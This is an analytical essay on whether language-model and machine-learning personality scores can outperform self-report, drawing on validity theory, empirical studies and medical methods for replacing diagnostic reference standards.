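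In Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis, for example, strangers' ratings of openness correlated 0.30 with each other but only 0.12 with self-reports. If self-reports correlate 0.60 with the trait, a stranger's rating must correlate 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 0.20, with it. Two strangers' ratings would then correlate only 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04, if the trait were all they had in common, so the other 0.26 would be reputation.

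Identity can matter for behaviour too. In *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life*, people's own ratings of their compassion and intellect predicted how much meat they ate, while informants' ratings didn't. The researchers suggest that seeing oneself as compassionate may matter more here than what others think, but they recommend McAbee and Connelly's model to test this properly. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, used an extended version of that model to separate moral character, moral identity and moral reputation in two samples totaling 458 people.

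Researchers could add a language model's scores to such an analysis to see what the model had learned. If a model trained on self-reports had picked up people's mistaken views of themselves, its scores should be related to both identity and the trait. A model trained on strangers' ratings might be related mainly to reputation.

The analysis defines the trait as whatever people and their informants agree on, which isn't necessarily the truth. A false story that someone tells about themselves will count as part of the trait if their friends believe it. If someone hides their worries well, their accurate report of those worries will count as identity, and a model that detected them could seem to have learned only how people see themselves. So the analysis is more useful for traits that other people have a fair chance of seeing.

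### How well machine scores pass these tests

Park and colleagues also ran the sort of test that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. They compared how self-reports and the model's scores correlated with 14 other variables, including life satisfaction, impulsiveness and political attitudes. In 60 of the 70 pairs of correlations, both had the same sign. The two patterns of correlations were very similar, correlating with each other at 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the trait. The model's scores were also fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.70 between consecutive six-month periods.

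This is good evidence that the scores mean something, but it doesn't do much to show whether the model is better than self-report. A noisy copy of the self-reports would have similar but weaker correlations with other variables, and Park and colleagues mostly found this pattern. Extraversion, for example, correlated 0.24 with life satisfaction when people rated themselves and 0.13 when the model rated them. However, the comparison favours self-report because most of the other variables were also self-reported.

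One of the differences suggests that the model may also have been measuring something else. People the model rated as more conscientious reported more visits to the doctor (a correlation of 0.12), while people who rated themselves as more conscientious reported slightly fewer (−0.05). Age could explain this, since older people tend to see doctors more often and also write differently.

Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers on inferring personality from digital records. Only 20% reported using separate data for training, tuning and testing. Without that separation, a model may do well by recognising people it has already seen. In a popular set of 10,000 short video clips, more than 80% of the tuning and testing clips came from the same videos as training clips.

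Using the papers that did separate their data, Novikov and colleagues put the highest credible correlations with self-report at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. That is lower than the 0.56 from the Facebook Likes study, which was too old for their review. They note that different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate with each other at 0.6 to 0.9 and conclude that we can't readily treat a model's predictions as estimates of the original traits.

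That comparison is a little unfair to the models. Two questionnaires share a method and a respondent, so we'd expect them to agree more than two different methods do. Friends' ratings are a better comparison, and in Connelly and Ones's data they correlated with self-reports at only 0.29 to 0.40. Hardly anyone concludes from this that friends are judging something other than personality.

The review's other findings are more worrying. The few studies available suggested that predicted traits are less stable than self-reported ones and less distinct from each other. Models trained on one kind of text also did much worse on other kinds. A model that has learned to recognise conscientiousness should recognise at least some of it in a new setting.

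Most of those models predate today's large language models, but recent results are mixed too. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring people's written answers to open-ended questions. All the methods showed some validity, but fine-tuned language models, which had extra training for the task, had the best psychometric performance and zero-shot models had the worst. This seems to conflict with the favourable zero-shot results that Wright and colleagues published the same year.

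Much of the difference comes from what each team compared. Chawota and colleagues compared scoring methods with each other on the same kind of material. Wright and colleagues compared zero-shot scores with benchmarks such as agreement between people and their friends. A zero-shot model can do as well as friends and still do worse than a fine-tuned model. This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because Wright and colleagues' benchmarks also included models built for the purpose. But a fine-tuned large language model is probably harder to beat than most earlier purpose-built models.

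The data also differed. Chawota and colleagues had a large enough sample to give fine-tuning a good chance of working. Wright and colleagues' samples were too small for that, but they used a different kind of material, recordings and diaries, and averaged seven models' scores, which will have removed some of each model's individual errors.

Fine-tuning a model on self-reports can also raise its agreement with them by teaching it their biases, as happened to Model 1 in the earlier worked example. To find out whether fine-tuned models measure the trait better, researchers would need to compare models with and without fine-tuning against informants' ratings or recordings.

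When Chawota and colleagues instead trained models to predict direct evaluations of the written answers, the average correlation rose to 0.83. Like the raters who watched job interviews, the evaluators judged only material that the models also had, so the figure doesn't show how well the text reflects the person.

Questions designed to bring out a particular trait also worked better than generic ones because people's answers contained more information about that trait. In Funder's terms, the researchers had made more relevant information available. Tailoring the questions may be a cheaper way to improve an assessment than using a better model.

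The instructions to a zero-shot model can also change what it estimates. Ringwald and colleagues asked their models to answer as the participant would. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* instead told GPT-4o that it was an expert psychologist and asked it to rate the person. Anyone who thinks the trait is the standard should prefer the second instruction, even if it lowers agreement with self-report.

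### Whether a loose theory can show that a measure is wrong

One objection to Cronbach and Meehl's approach is that a developer can always explain away a bad result. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that when a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the design of the study may be at fault. If a model's conscientiousness scores are unrelated to missed deadlines, its developer can say that deadlines depend more on workload than on conscientiousness.

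Borsboom also complains that psychology has "nomological sketchwork" instead of networks. If our theory of intelligence is only that it goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many attributes fit that description, and a test of any of them would pass as a test of intelligence.

One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples shows how loose these theories can be. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory has a "psychopathic deviate" scale, which its developers based on hospital patients with that kind of diagnosis. Later studies found high scores among professional actors, nurses whose supervisors described them as "not shy", and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician familiar with the questionnaire would have guessed these results. A sceptic might reply that a theory that fits such different groups could fit almost anyone.

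I think this objection is right about much of psychology but doesn't defeat the approach. If clinicians predict a high score for careless hunters before seeing the data, a low score counts against them. Cronbach and Meehl themselves thought the negative evidence was enough to reject the Rorschach inkblot test and its system of interpretation as a whole. Schimmack (2021) argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the trouble is that few researchers follow their advice and quantify construct validity. Developers could do so by stating in advance roughly how large each correlation should be, including the ones that should be close to zero.

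It is harder to choose between two reasonably good measures this way. The self-reports and model scores in Park and colleagues' study had such similar relations with other variables that a loose theory would fit both. It would be better to study people on whom the two measures disagree. If the model is right about people who rate themselves as highly conscientious but get low model scores, they should miss more deadlines than people with the same self-ratings and high model scores. To show that the model is more accurate overall, and not just that it adds information, researchers would also have to test whether self-ratings add less to predictions from model scores than model scores add to predictions from self-ratings.

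### Whether there is a trait to measure

A deeper objection is that there may be no underlying trait that causes the behaviour. People who meet deadlines also tend to keep tidy desks, and "conscientiousness" may just be our word for that pattern. Hogan Assessments, a test publisher, argues that the existence of traits is doubtful on genetic and neuropsychological grounds. It also argues that if validity means measuring a trait accurately, nobody could ever establish that a test is valid. The company has a commercial interest in a definition of validity that its personality tests can meet, but the objection still deserves an answer.

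The three-source estimate can't show that a trait exists, because it gives an answer whether or not there is one. Keeping a diary helps people to meet deadlines, and meeting deadlines may leave them more time to tidy up. If habits support each other like this, they will occur together even without a single underlying cause. Self-reports, friends' ratings and model judgments could all reflect this pattern, and the arithmetic would be the same as if a trait had produced it.

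Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the causal claim about traits applies to differences between people, and not necessarily to what happens inside any one of them. We can then suppose that people differ in conscientiousness and that these differences lead to different scores, without having to find a part of the brain that makes someone tidy. This makes the view easier to accept, but the differences must still be something more than the scores themselves, and someone who thinks that traits are only summaries can reasonably ask what that is.

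Another reply is to accept that traits are summaries. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs that do little more than describe a group of related behaviours. A summary can still be right or wrong, as a batting average can. If conscientiousness is a person's long-run record of meeting deadlines, keeping promises and so on, a model's estimate could be closer to that record than the person's own.

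If the trait were just a summary of someone's behaviour, it couldn't cause that behaviour, so we would lose Borsboom's causal explanation. But researchers could at least partly observe the ground truth. They would have to decide which behaviours to include and how much weight to give each one. An employer might care mostly about deadlines and a spouse mostly about promises, and a model could beat self-report on one summary and lose on the other.

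## The view that prediction and intended use decide

On this view, self-report remains the standard only until another measure works better for the intended use. An employer who wants people who meet deadlines, for example, needs to know whether the model's score or the applicant's self-reported score better identifies such people. The employer can decide this without knowing whether conscientiousness causes behaviour or only summarises it.

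The simpler version of this view counts a judgment as better if it more accurately predicts how people behave and how their lives turn out. The other version comes from educational testing. In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that researchers validate the conclusions people draw from a test's scores and the uses they make of them, rather than the test itself. Michael Kane, another testing specialist, later turned this idea into a procedure in which developers write down the assumptions that lead from a person's answers to a decision, then concentrate on testing the most doubtful ones.

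Suppose a chatbot gives a job applicant 70 out of 100 for conscientiousness. An employer who hires on that basis assumes that the applicant would get about 70 again if the chatbot asked different questions. The employer also assumes that people who score 70 work more carefully than people who score 50, and that using the score will get the company better staff than ignoring it. The last assumption could be false even if the others are true, for example if the company already picks the same people through interviews.

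The evidence needed for a score depends on how the score will be used. A researcher who wants to know whether conscientiousness lengthens life needs a score that doesn't partly measure income, because income also affects how long people live. A score that partly measured income might predict longevity better, but it would be less useful for answering the researcher's question. It might still be acceptable to an insurer that only wanted to forecast deaths.

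A score can predict recovery well without helping a clinic choose between two therapies. For example, 70% of patients with high scores and 40% of patients with low scores might recover, whichever therapy they get. To justify using a model's score to choose a therapy, the clinic would have to show that patients do better when the score guides the choice than when their self-reports do.

Borsboom, who thinks a test is valid only if the attribute causes the scores, could reply that all this concerns usefulness and not measurement. That is a fair objection to anyone who shows that a score is useful and still calls it a measure of conscientiousness.

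### What the Facebook Likes model predicted

Youyou and colleagues compared how well personality ratings from the model, the participants and their friends predicted 13 outcomes. They entered the five trait scores from each source into a regression. The model's ratings predicted every outcome except life satisfaction better than the friends' ratings did, but they outperformed self-ratings on only four.

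| Outcome on which the model beat self-ratings | Source of the outcome | How Likes could predict it without measuring a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Facebook | Heavy users tend to have more friends and more Likes |
| Facebook activity | Facebook | Liking pages is a Facebook activity |
| Substance use | Participants | People Like bars and brands of drink |
| Field of study | Participants | Students Like pages about their subject |

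On the other nine, which included depression, impulsiveness and physical health, self-ratings did about as well as the model or better.

The correlation with network size was 0.24 for the model's predictions, 0.23 for self-ratings and 0.17 for friends' ratings. The model's lead over self-ratings is tiny. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 57.7% of people in the top half of the model's predictions would have larger networks than the median, compared with 57.4% for self-ratings. Distinguishing that difference from chance would require a sample of roughly 30,000.

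The lead over friends is larger, but each friend answered only ten questions, or two per trait, while the participants answered 100. Bleidorn and Hopwood report agreement of 0.38 between human judges in the study. With agreement that low, averaging five friends' ratings would raise the friends' figure from 0.17 to about 0.24, the same as the model's. Bleidorn and Hopwood add that the researchers had optimised the model, but not the friends' ratings, to match self-ratings.

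Network size and Facebook activity are also poor tests because they come from the same website as the Likes. Someone who spends hours a day on Facebook will probably have more Facebook friends and more Likes than an equally sociable person who rarely logs in. How often people see their friends would be a fairer test.

The results for substance use and field of study are more impressive in one respect, because participants reported both themselves, so any habits in how they answer questions should have helped their self-ratings predict them. Youyou and colleagues point out that the model's ratings still predicted them better. But Likes can reveal these outcomes directly. A student who Likes a page about circuit design probably isn't studying French, however open to experience they are. If such pages affect the openness score, the score will predict field of study partly by detecting interests.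 Bleidorn and Hopwood raise this possibility about the model's scores in general.

Youyou and colleagues also note that models trained to predict such outcomes directly from Likes can be even more accurate. Someone who cared only about prediction would therefore have no reason to estimate personality first.

*Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning* (Idani, 2017), a Cambridge thesis based on data from the same Facebook project, summarises earlier research as showing that self-reports "consistently outperform machine-ratings" in predicting outside variables. Idani then built a more elaborate model and found that it did as well as questionnaires, which would make it a good substitute for a questionnaire but not a better judge.

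### How a score can predict well without measuring the trait

Suppose conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with how far people get in education. Family wealth has a correlation of 0.4 with education and, to keep things simple, is unrelated to conscientiousness. A model produces a "conscientiousness" score that gives a weight of 0.5 to conscientiousness and 0.87 to wealth, with everything on a standardized scale. The score's correlation with education is

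0.5 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 0.4 = 0.45

| Score | Correlation with conscientiousness | Correlation with education | Correlation with education among equally wealthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure of conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Model's score | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Wealth alone | 0.00 | 0.40 | – |

The model's score predicts education more than twice as well as a perfect measure of conscientiousness does, although only a quarter of the score's variance comes from conscientiousness. A university that used the score to find hard-working students would mostly be selecting for rich parents. Among equally wealthy people, the score's advantage over the perfect measure disappears.

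Checking whether the model's score improves on self-report wouldn't reveal the problem. Even a perfect self-report would explain only 4% of the variation in education, and adding the model's score would raise this to 20%. If we started with the model's score, adding the perfect self-report would raise the figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The model would look like a much better judge of conscientiousness unless the researchers also accounted for wealth.

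Something similar could explain a result that Bleidorn and Hopwood describe. In 2017, Youyou and colleagues found that romantic partners' personalities were more alike when models judged them from Likes or posts (correlations of 0.20 to 0.47) than when partners rated themselves (below 0.15). The researchers argued that self-reports understate the similarity because partners compare themselves with each other. They may be right, but partners also tend to be close in age, live in the same place and enjoy the same music, and a score that reflected any of these would make their personalities look alike.

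Psychologists have built personality tests purely for prediction before. The developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory chose questions solely because patients with a particular diagnosis answered them differently from other people. According to Bleidorn and Hopwood, the test was a powerful predictor, but it was unclear what some of the questions had to do with the disorders, and the diagnoses were unreliable. Researchers began referring to the scales by number rather than name, and later versions relied less on the puzzling questions.

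Using numbers was at least honest. A developer who can show only that a score predicts grades could likewise call it a grade predictor, so that nobody mistakes it for a measure of conscientiousness.

### Checking whether a score predicts through the trait

The most direct check is to compare people of the same age, sex and family background. If conscientious people earn more because they are conscientious, comparing people with the same income will hide part of the trait's effect. Parents' income when the person was a child is a safer control.

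With those controls in place, researchers can reasonably ask how much the model's score improves on predictions from self-report, if at all. The outcome should also be measured by a method that relies on neither the participants' own answers nor the website that supplied the model's data.

The predictions should also be specific to the trait. A conscientiousness score should predict missed deadlines better than the same model's agreeableness score does. If a model gives fluent writers higher scores on several traits, those scores may all predict the same things.

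### College students interviewed by a chatbot

In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, Fan, Sun and colleagues used better outcomes than the Facebook study did. They asked 1,444 undergraduates to talk to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and fill in a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, then trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from what the students typed. For 407 students, they also obtained grades from the university registrar and peer ratings of how well each student had adjusted to college.

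Auburn University's *Auburn professor's research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one's personality* (2023) says that the chatbot can infer traits "as well as or better than" self-report, though it also reports Fan's caution about replacing questionnaires. The study's abstract is more modest, describing the chatbot scores' ability to predict outcomes as low but better than that of self-report in some analyses.

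Adding a model's score to self-report can improve a prediction even when the score alone predicts no better than self-report. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.15 with grades, and their correlation with each other is 0.48, the average agreement in the study. Either one alone would explain 2.3% of the variation in grades, and both together would explain 3.0%, so each adds the same amount to the other.

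The improvement seems to remain after one important control. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues report in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* that the chatbot scores improved predictions of academic performance even after Fan and colleagues had controlled for self-reports and scores on the ACT, a college admissions test. So the improvement doesn't come only from the abilities that the ACT measures. Removing random error from the self-reports probably didn't contribute much either, since a 300-item questionnaire contains little of it.

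The study provides weaker evidence that the predictions are specific to the trait. Sun's employer, Kansas State University (2023), reports, for example, that the chatbot's extraversion scores improved predictions of both grades and adjustment. It makes sense that extraverts settle into college more easily. But self-rated extraversion was almost unrelated to academic achievement in Connelly and Ones's data, so it is odd that a better measure of extraversion should predict grades.

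One explanation is that the extraversion score also reflects something other than extraversion, such as how much effort the student put into the conversation. The model's scores for different traits correlated with each other at 0.35 on average, which is high compared with their 0.48 agreement with self-report. PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* (2024) also notes that the chatbot used default questions that nobody had designed to bring out personality traits. The study is good evidence that typed conversation contains useful information missing from a questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that this information is about the traits the scores are named after.

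Sylvara and colleagues tried more relevant questions. Their chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults how they had behaved in particular situations at work. The scores, especially those from a language model not trained for the task, improved somewhat on self-report in predicting organizational citizenship, which is helpful behaviour outside a person's job duties. But participants reported that behaviour themselves, and someone who tells the chatbot about staying late to help a colleague will probably also tick the box for helping colleagues.

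People also wrote less to the chatbot than they said to human interviewers, which left less evidence to score. The scores for different traits were again hard to tell apart.

### Childhood essays, teachers and genes

Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, studied a much longer-term prediction, using essays by British children born in one week of 1958. Researchers had asked the children at age 11 to imagine they were 25 and write about their lives, and the essays were about 250 words long. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, added several hundred measures of vocabulary, grammar and tone, and trained a combination of machine-learning methods to predict the children's abilities, behaviour and later education.

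Wolfram compared the essays with teachers' assessments at the same age and with polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences associated with a trait. Here is the percentage of variation that each explained in people whose data Wolfram hadn't used for training:

| Outcome | Essays | Teachers | Genetic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability at 11 | 57% | 62% | 15% |
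| Education by age 33 | 26% | 29% | 19% |
| Occupational aspiration | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Motivation at school | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Disruptive behaviour | 8% | 19% | 4% |
| Anxious or withdrawn behaviour | 3% | 8% | 1% |

If prediction is the standard, the essays did well. A page of a child's writing predicted education 22 years later almost as accurately as the child's teachers did. The three sources together explained 38% of the variation in education. Teachers were clearly more accurate on disruptive behaviour, which they had seen and which an essay about being 25 may not reveal.

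Family background explains only part of this. Parents' education alone explained 12% of the variation in the children's education, and a model that also included social class, crowding at home and similar facts explained 18% to 19%. The essays alone explained 26%, so a model with both the essays and these facts should explain at least that much. If the figures come from comparable groups of children, the essays add at least seven percentage points to what family background explains.

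We can't tell how much of the essays' remaining 19 points reflects family background. Children of educated parents tend to know more words, so a model could use a child's vocabulary to predict a lot about the family.

The table also suggests that the essays don't predict education mainly through personality. They explained 57% of the variation in ability but only 8% in motivation, the table's closest measure to conscientiousness. Using the education prediction to measure a child's diligence would therefore repeat the mistake in the wealth example. The essays did contain some information about personality. They explained over 10% of the variation in openness and agreeableness at age 50, a correlation of just over 0.3 across nearly 40 years.

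Wolfram doesn't claim to have beaten self-report, and the comparison doesn't include it. The essays are partly a kind of self-report, because children who hoped to become doctors could say so.

Wolfram's handling of the genetic data shows how the intended use affects what counts as a fault. Groups with different ancestry can differ in genes and social circumstances, so researchers who want to know what genes cause usually correct for ancestry. Wolfram didn't, because the aim was prediction and the correction might remove useful information. That is reasonable for a forecast, but explaining why children differ in education would require the correction.

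### Job applicants

Job applicants have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but exaggeration changes their ranking only if some do it more than others. It therefore damages self-report less than an employer might expect, and a model may not beat self-report easily.

Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and its only fault, when nothing is at stake, is random error. Its scores then correlate 0.89 with the trait. If applicants exaggerate by amounts unrelated to the trait, with a standard deviation half the trait's, the correlation falls to 0.82. This is still higher than the Likes model's accuracy of 0.63 under the same assumption about reliability. The questionnaire's correlation would fall that low only if exaggeration varied more between applicants than the trait does.

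The employer would still notice a difference among the applicants at the top of the list. In this example, the highest-scoring tenth exaggerate by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the average applicant. The damage would be greater if the least conscientious applicants exaggerated the most.

Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, studied 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, matching job candidates with similar professionals who weren't applying for jobs. Everyone filled in a questionnaire and answered a chatbot's open-ended questions, each about one aspect of a trait. The wish to look good affected the chatbot's scores less than the questionnaire's, but the chatbot's scores didn't significantly predict real-world outcomes.

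The second result matters more, because even random scores would be immune to exaggeration, and they wouldn't measure conscientiousness. However, the study can't rule out a modest ability to predict. Even with outcomes for all 159 people, it would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time.

Trying to remove exaggeration from self-reports can also remove real information. Dukanovic and Krpan cite research suggesting that the tendency to give socially approved answers partly reflects lasting traits, such as conformity. Applicants who know which answers sound good may also understand what good work involves.

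Applicants can adapt to a model too. Once they learn that long, detailed answers raise their scores, some will pad their answers or ask another language model to write them. The scores may then stop predicting what they used to. The students who talked to Fan and colleagues' chatbot weren't competing for a job, and evidence from volunteers like them isn't enough to show that the scores would stay predictive for applicants.

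To justify preferring the model's score, an employer would need to assess real applicants with both the model and a self-report questionnaire, then compare each score with how well the applicants later did the job. Supervisors who rate their work shouldn't see either score. Records of finished work would be better than supervisors' ratings, because an articulate employee may impress both the supervisor and the model. The employer should also compare the model with other available evidence. Former colleagues' ratings, for example, may predict job performance better than self-report does, and a model that beats only the questionnaire might not be worth buying.

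Such a study is limited because the employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. If the employer hires only people with high model scores, the range of scores will also be too narrow to judge the model properly. The cleanest solution is to hire some applicants without looking at either score, which is expensive but may be practical for a large employer with many similar jobs.

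### Mistakes and appeals

Even the more accurate score may not be the better one to use, because some mistakes cost more than others. Imagine 200 applicants, half of whom would do the job well:

| | Good applicants rejected | Poor applicants hired | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Model | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The model makes fewer mistakes. If hiring a poor applicant is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the model also has the lower weighted total of mistakes, 85 against the questionnaire's 140. If rejecting a good applicant is twice as bad as hiring a poor one, the questionnaire has the lower total, 80 against 95. Measuring accuracy can't settle which weighting is right, and the people involved may disagree, since the employer bears the harm of a bad hire while a rejected good applicant bears most of the harm of the rejection.

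Messick thought that harm to a group could also count against using a test if a flaw in the measurement caused the harm. Suppose a warehouse uses a model that gives lower conscientiousness scores to people with small vocabularies. Applicants using their second language will lose jobs for a reason unrelated to how carefully they work. Even if the model predicts better than self-report on average, the warehouse would have good reason not to use it on these applicants.

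An applicant who can contest a score may expose such mistakes. They can point to a question they misread on a questionnaire, but it may be impossible to say which words lowered a model's score. PsyPost notes that the deep-learning models behind the chatbot scores aren't always interpretable or clearly connected to theories of personality. European data protection law restricts important decisions made entirely by computer. In many of the cases where it allows them, people have the right to contest the decision and to have a human review it.

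A review is useful only if the reviewer has new evidence. If an applicant claims to be reliable but the model gives them a low score, rereading the score won't show which is right, and the employer had already decided not to trust the applicant's word. A short trial task or a call to a former manager could settle the question. Employers could also give the trial task to a random sample of rejected applicants, including those who don't complain, to learn how often the model rejects people who can do the job.

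## How medicine and physics replace a measurement standard

To decide whether a new diagnostic test is better than the one they use, doctors normally score it against the reference standard, the best test currently accepted. But if the new test is better than the standard, this method can make it look worse.

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have a disease. The old test detects 80% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result to 99% of those who aren't (its specificity). The new test has a sensitivity of 95% and the same specificity. Their errors are independent, so the new test is no more likely to miss an ill person because the old one did. On average, the results would be:

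| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 76 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 99.9% |
| Positive only on the new test | 19 | 8.9 | 27.9 | 68% |
| Positive only on the old test | 4 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 31% |
| Negative on both tests | 1 | 882.1 | 883.1 | 0.1% |

The old test is positive for 89 people, and the new test is also positive for 76.1 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 85.5%. The old test is negative for 911 people, and the new test is also negative for 883.1 of them, for an apparent specificity of 96.9%. The old test, scored against itself, gets 100% on both. Of the 27.9 people counted as the new test's false positives, 19 are ill people whom the old test missed.

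*The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* replaces "sensitivity" and "specificity" with "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" when the comparison test may be wrong. The calculations are the same, but the new names don't imply that anyone knows who is ill. *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* ranks agreement with an existing test as the lowest level of evidence, and warns that agreement may be low when the new test is better. The Facebook Likes model's correlation of 0.56 with self-report is likewise evidence of agreement with an existing test.

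### Following up the disagreements

Doctors could probably resolve this by following up the people who were positive on only one test. Based on the table, they would find that 68% of those positive only on the new test were ill, compared with 31% of those positive only on the old test.

In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) recommend concentrating on these disagreements. When two tests agree about someone, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't show which test is better. In the example, the tests disagree on 40.8 people. The new test is right about 27.9 of them and the old test about 12.9. That difference of 15 equals the difference in their total mistakes, since the new test makes 14 and the old test makes 29.

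Their second principle is that a fair umpire can settle the disagreements. A fair umpire is a third measure that may be imperfect but is informative and does not favour either test. Suppose it detects only 30% of ill people, is negative for 99% of healthy people and makes errors unrelated to those of the two tests. It would be positive for 21% of the people who were positive only on the new test and 10% of those who were positive only on the old one. The higher rate in the first group indicates that the new test is better, even though the umpire misses most ill people.

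Counting how often the umpire agrees with each test could give the wrong answer. This umpire is usually negative, so it would agree with the old test in 23.4 of the 40.8 disagreements. Comparing the two percentages avoids the problem here. If one test is positive for far more people than the other, researchers must also weigh the extra cases it finds against its extra false alarms.

Under the third principle, Glasziou and his co-authors accept several kinds of evidence as an umpire, including what happens to patients later, how they respond to treatment, whether they were exposed to a cause of the disease, and the results of other tests. None of these has to be a perfect record of who was ill.

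Following up only the disagreements can show which test is better, but not how accurate either one is. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that methodologists usually advise against using it to estimate accuracy because the estimates are biased. If we accepted every agreement in the example as correct and settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the new test's apparent sensitivity would rise from 85.5% to 93.3%, even though the coin tosses add no information about the disease.

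Researchers still use this method. In May 2026, *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, used a third test to recheck disagreements for four viruses, and judged both tests against the majority result. A modified version of the method also uses the third test on some of the cases where the first two agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

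It is also easy to choose a biased way of settling disagreements between two methods. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) compared an AI system with radiologists' reports on scans for blood clots in the lungs. Two doctors reviewed the disagreements, but they could see both the report and the AI's output, so either could have influenced them. Hiding both would have made the comparison more convincing.

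### Tuberculosis without a gold standard

Many people infected with tuberculosis have no symptoms, and no test can identify them with certainty. For nearly a century, doctors had only a skin test, which can also react to the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. Newer blood tests measure how immune cells respond to the bacterium.

*A 100 year update on diagnosis of tuberculosis infection* explains that researchers evaluated the blood tests by checking them against active tuberculosis and against how much contact people had had with an infectious patient. Contact is a cause of infection, and researchers can record it without using either the blood tests or the skin test. Pai, Dheda and colleagues (2007) report in *T-cell assays for the diagnosis of latent tuberculosis infection* that in places where tuberculosis is rare, the blood tests tracked exposure better than the skin test did. The vaccine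 also affected the blood tests less.

Exposure would be a biased standard for judging the skin test if vaccinated people also tended to have more contact with the disease. Some of the test's false positives would then occur in people with high exposure, making the test look more accurate than it is. Researchers would need to compare people with the same vaccination history.

The blood tests do less well when judged by who later develops active tuberculosis. NHS's *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test* summarises a British study in which, when researchers took vaccination into account in reading the skin test, it predicted the disease about as well as the two common blood tests.

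The two umpires needn't contradict each other, because many infected people never develop active disease. The result also suggests that fixing a known fault in the old standard can sometimes make replacing it unnecessary. If people's ratings of their own conscientiousness depend heavily on which colleagues they compare themselves with, a questionnaire that specifies the comparison might remove much of a model's advantage.

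### Standards built from several sources

In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (August 2026), White, Langendam and colleagues looked for research on how to replace a reference standard. They screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 relevant ones. Seven were about methods and six established a standard for a particular condition. Five of those six combined several tests into a composite standard instead of choosing a single replacement.

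White and colleagues suggest first deciding whether the standard is for patient care or research, then showing that the current one is imperfect, comparing the candidates, and asking whether a change would improve care. They also call for formal guidance, which medicine still lacks, so psychologists can borrow methods from medicine but not an agreed procedure.

A composite standard applies a fixed rule, such as counting someone as ill if any of three tests is positive. That rule relies on the tests seldom raising false alarms. If each test has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, with independent errors, the rule detects 99.2% of ill people. In a group of 100 ill and 900 healthy people, it also labels about 27 healthy people as ill, so about 21% of the people it labels as ill are healthy. Requiring all three tests to be positive almost eliminates false alarms but detects only 51% of ill people.

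Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that leaving a new test out of the composite standard used to judge it avoids counting the test's agreement with itself as accuracy. A composite standard for conscientiousness could combine friends' ratings with work records, but it shouldn't include the model's score. If the aim is to compare the model with self-report, the standard should leave out self-report too.

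Expert panels rely on judgment instead of a fixed rule. Several specialists review everything known about a patient and decide whether the disease is present. This method assumes that they don't all make the same mistake and that the test under evaluation doesn't influence them. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013) found that 37% of the studies using panels were in psychiatry, more than in any other field. Only 31% of the studies withheld the new test's result from the panel.

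*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a 2025 review of 318 later studies, found that 29% used no more than two experts. In 27%, the panel discussed every case to reach a consensus, which can correct an oversight but also lets one confident expert sway the others. Only 5% recorded how uncertain the experts were about each patient. If every psychologist on a panel took fluent speech as a sign of conscientiousness, a model with the same bias would appear accurate.

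Latent class models treat each person's true condition as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of test results. They resemble the three-source estimate described earlier, but apply to yes-or-no tests. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of people with each pattern supply seven independent figures, since the shares must add up to 100%, and there are seven unknowns to estimate (the proportion of people who are ill and the sensitivity and specificity of each test). Two tests in one population supply only three independent figures for five unknowns.

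The basic method assumes that the tests' errors are independent once we know who is ill. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that this assumption often fails because tests measure the same substance or all work less well in mild cases. If two of the three tests always give identical results, a latent class model can fit the data perfectly by treating those two as infallible and attributing every disagreement to errors in the third. With two very similar language models and a questionnaire, it could likewise attribute most disagreements to errors in the questionnaire.

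*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* (October 2025) shows how hard it is to defend the assumption that tests are independent. The researchers considered three typhoid tests independent because they detect different things. But two of the tests look for antibodies, so both could miss a patient whose body hasn't made many yet.

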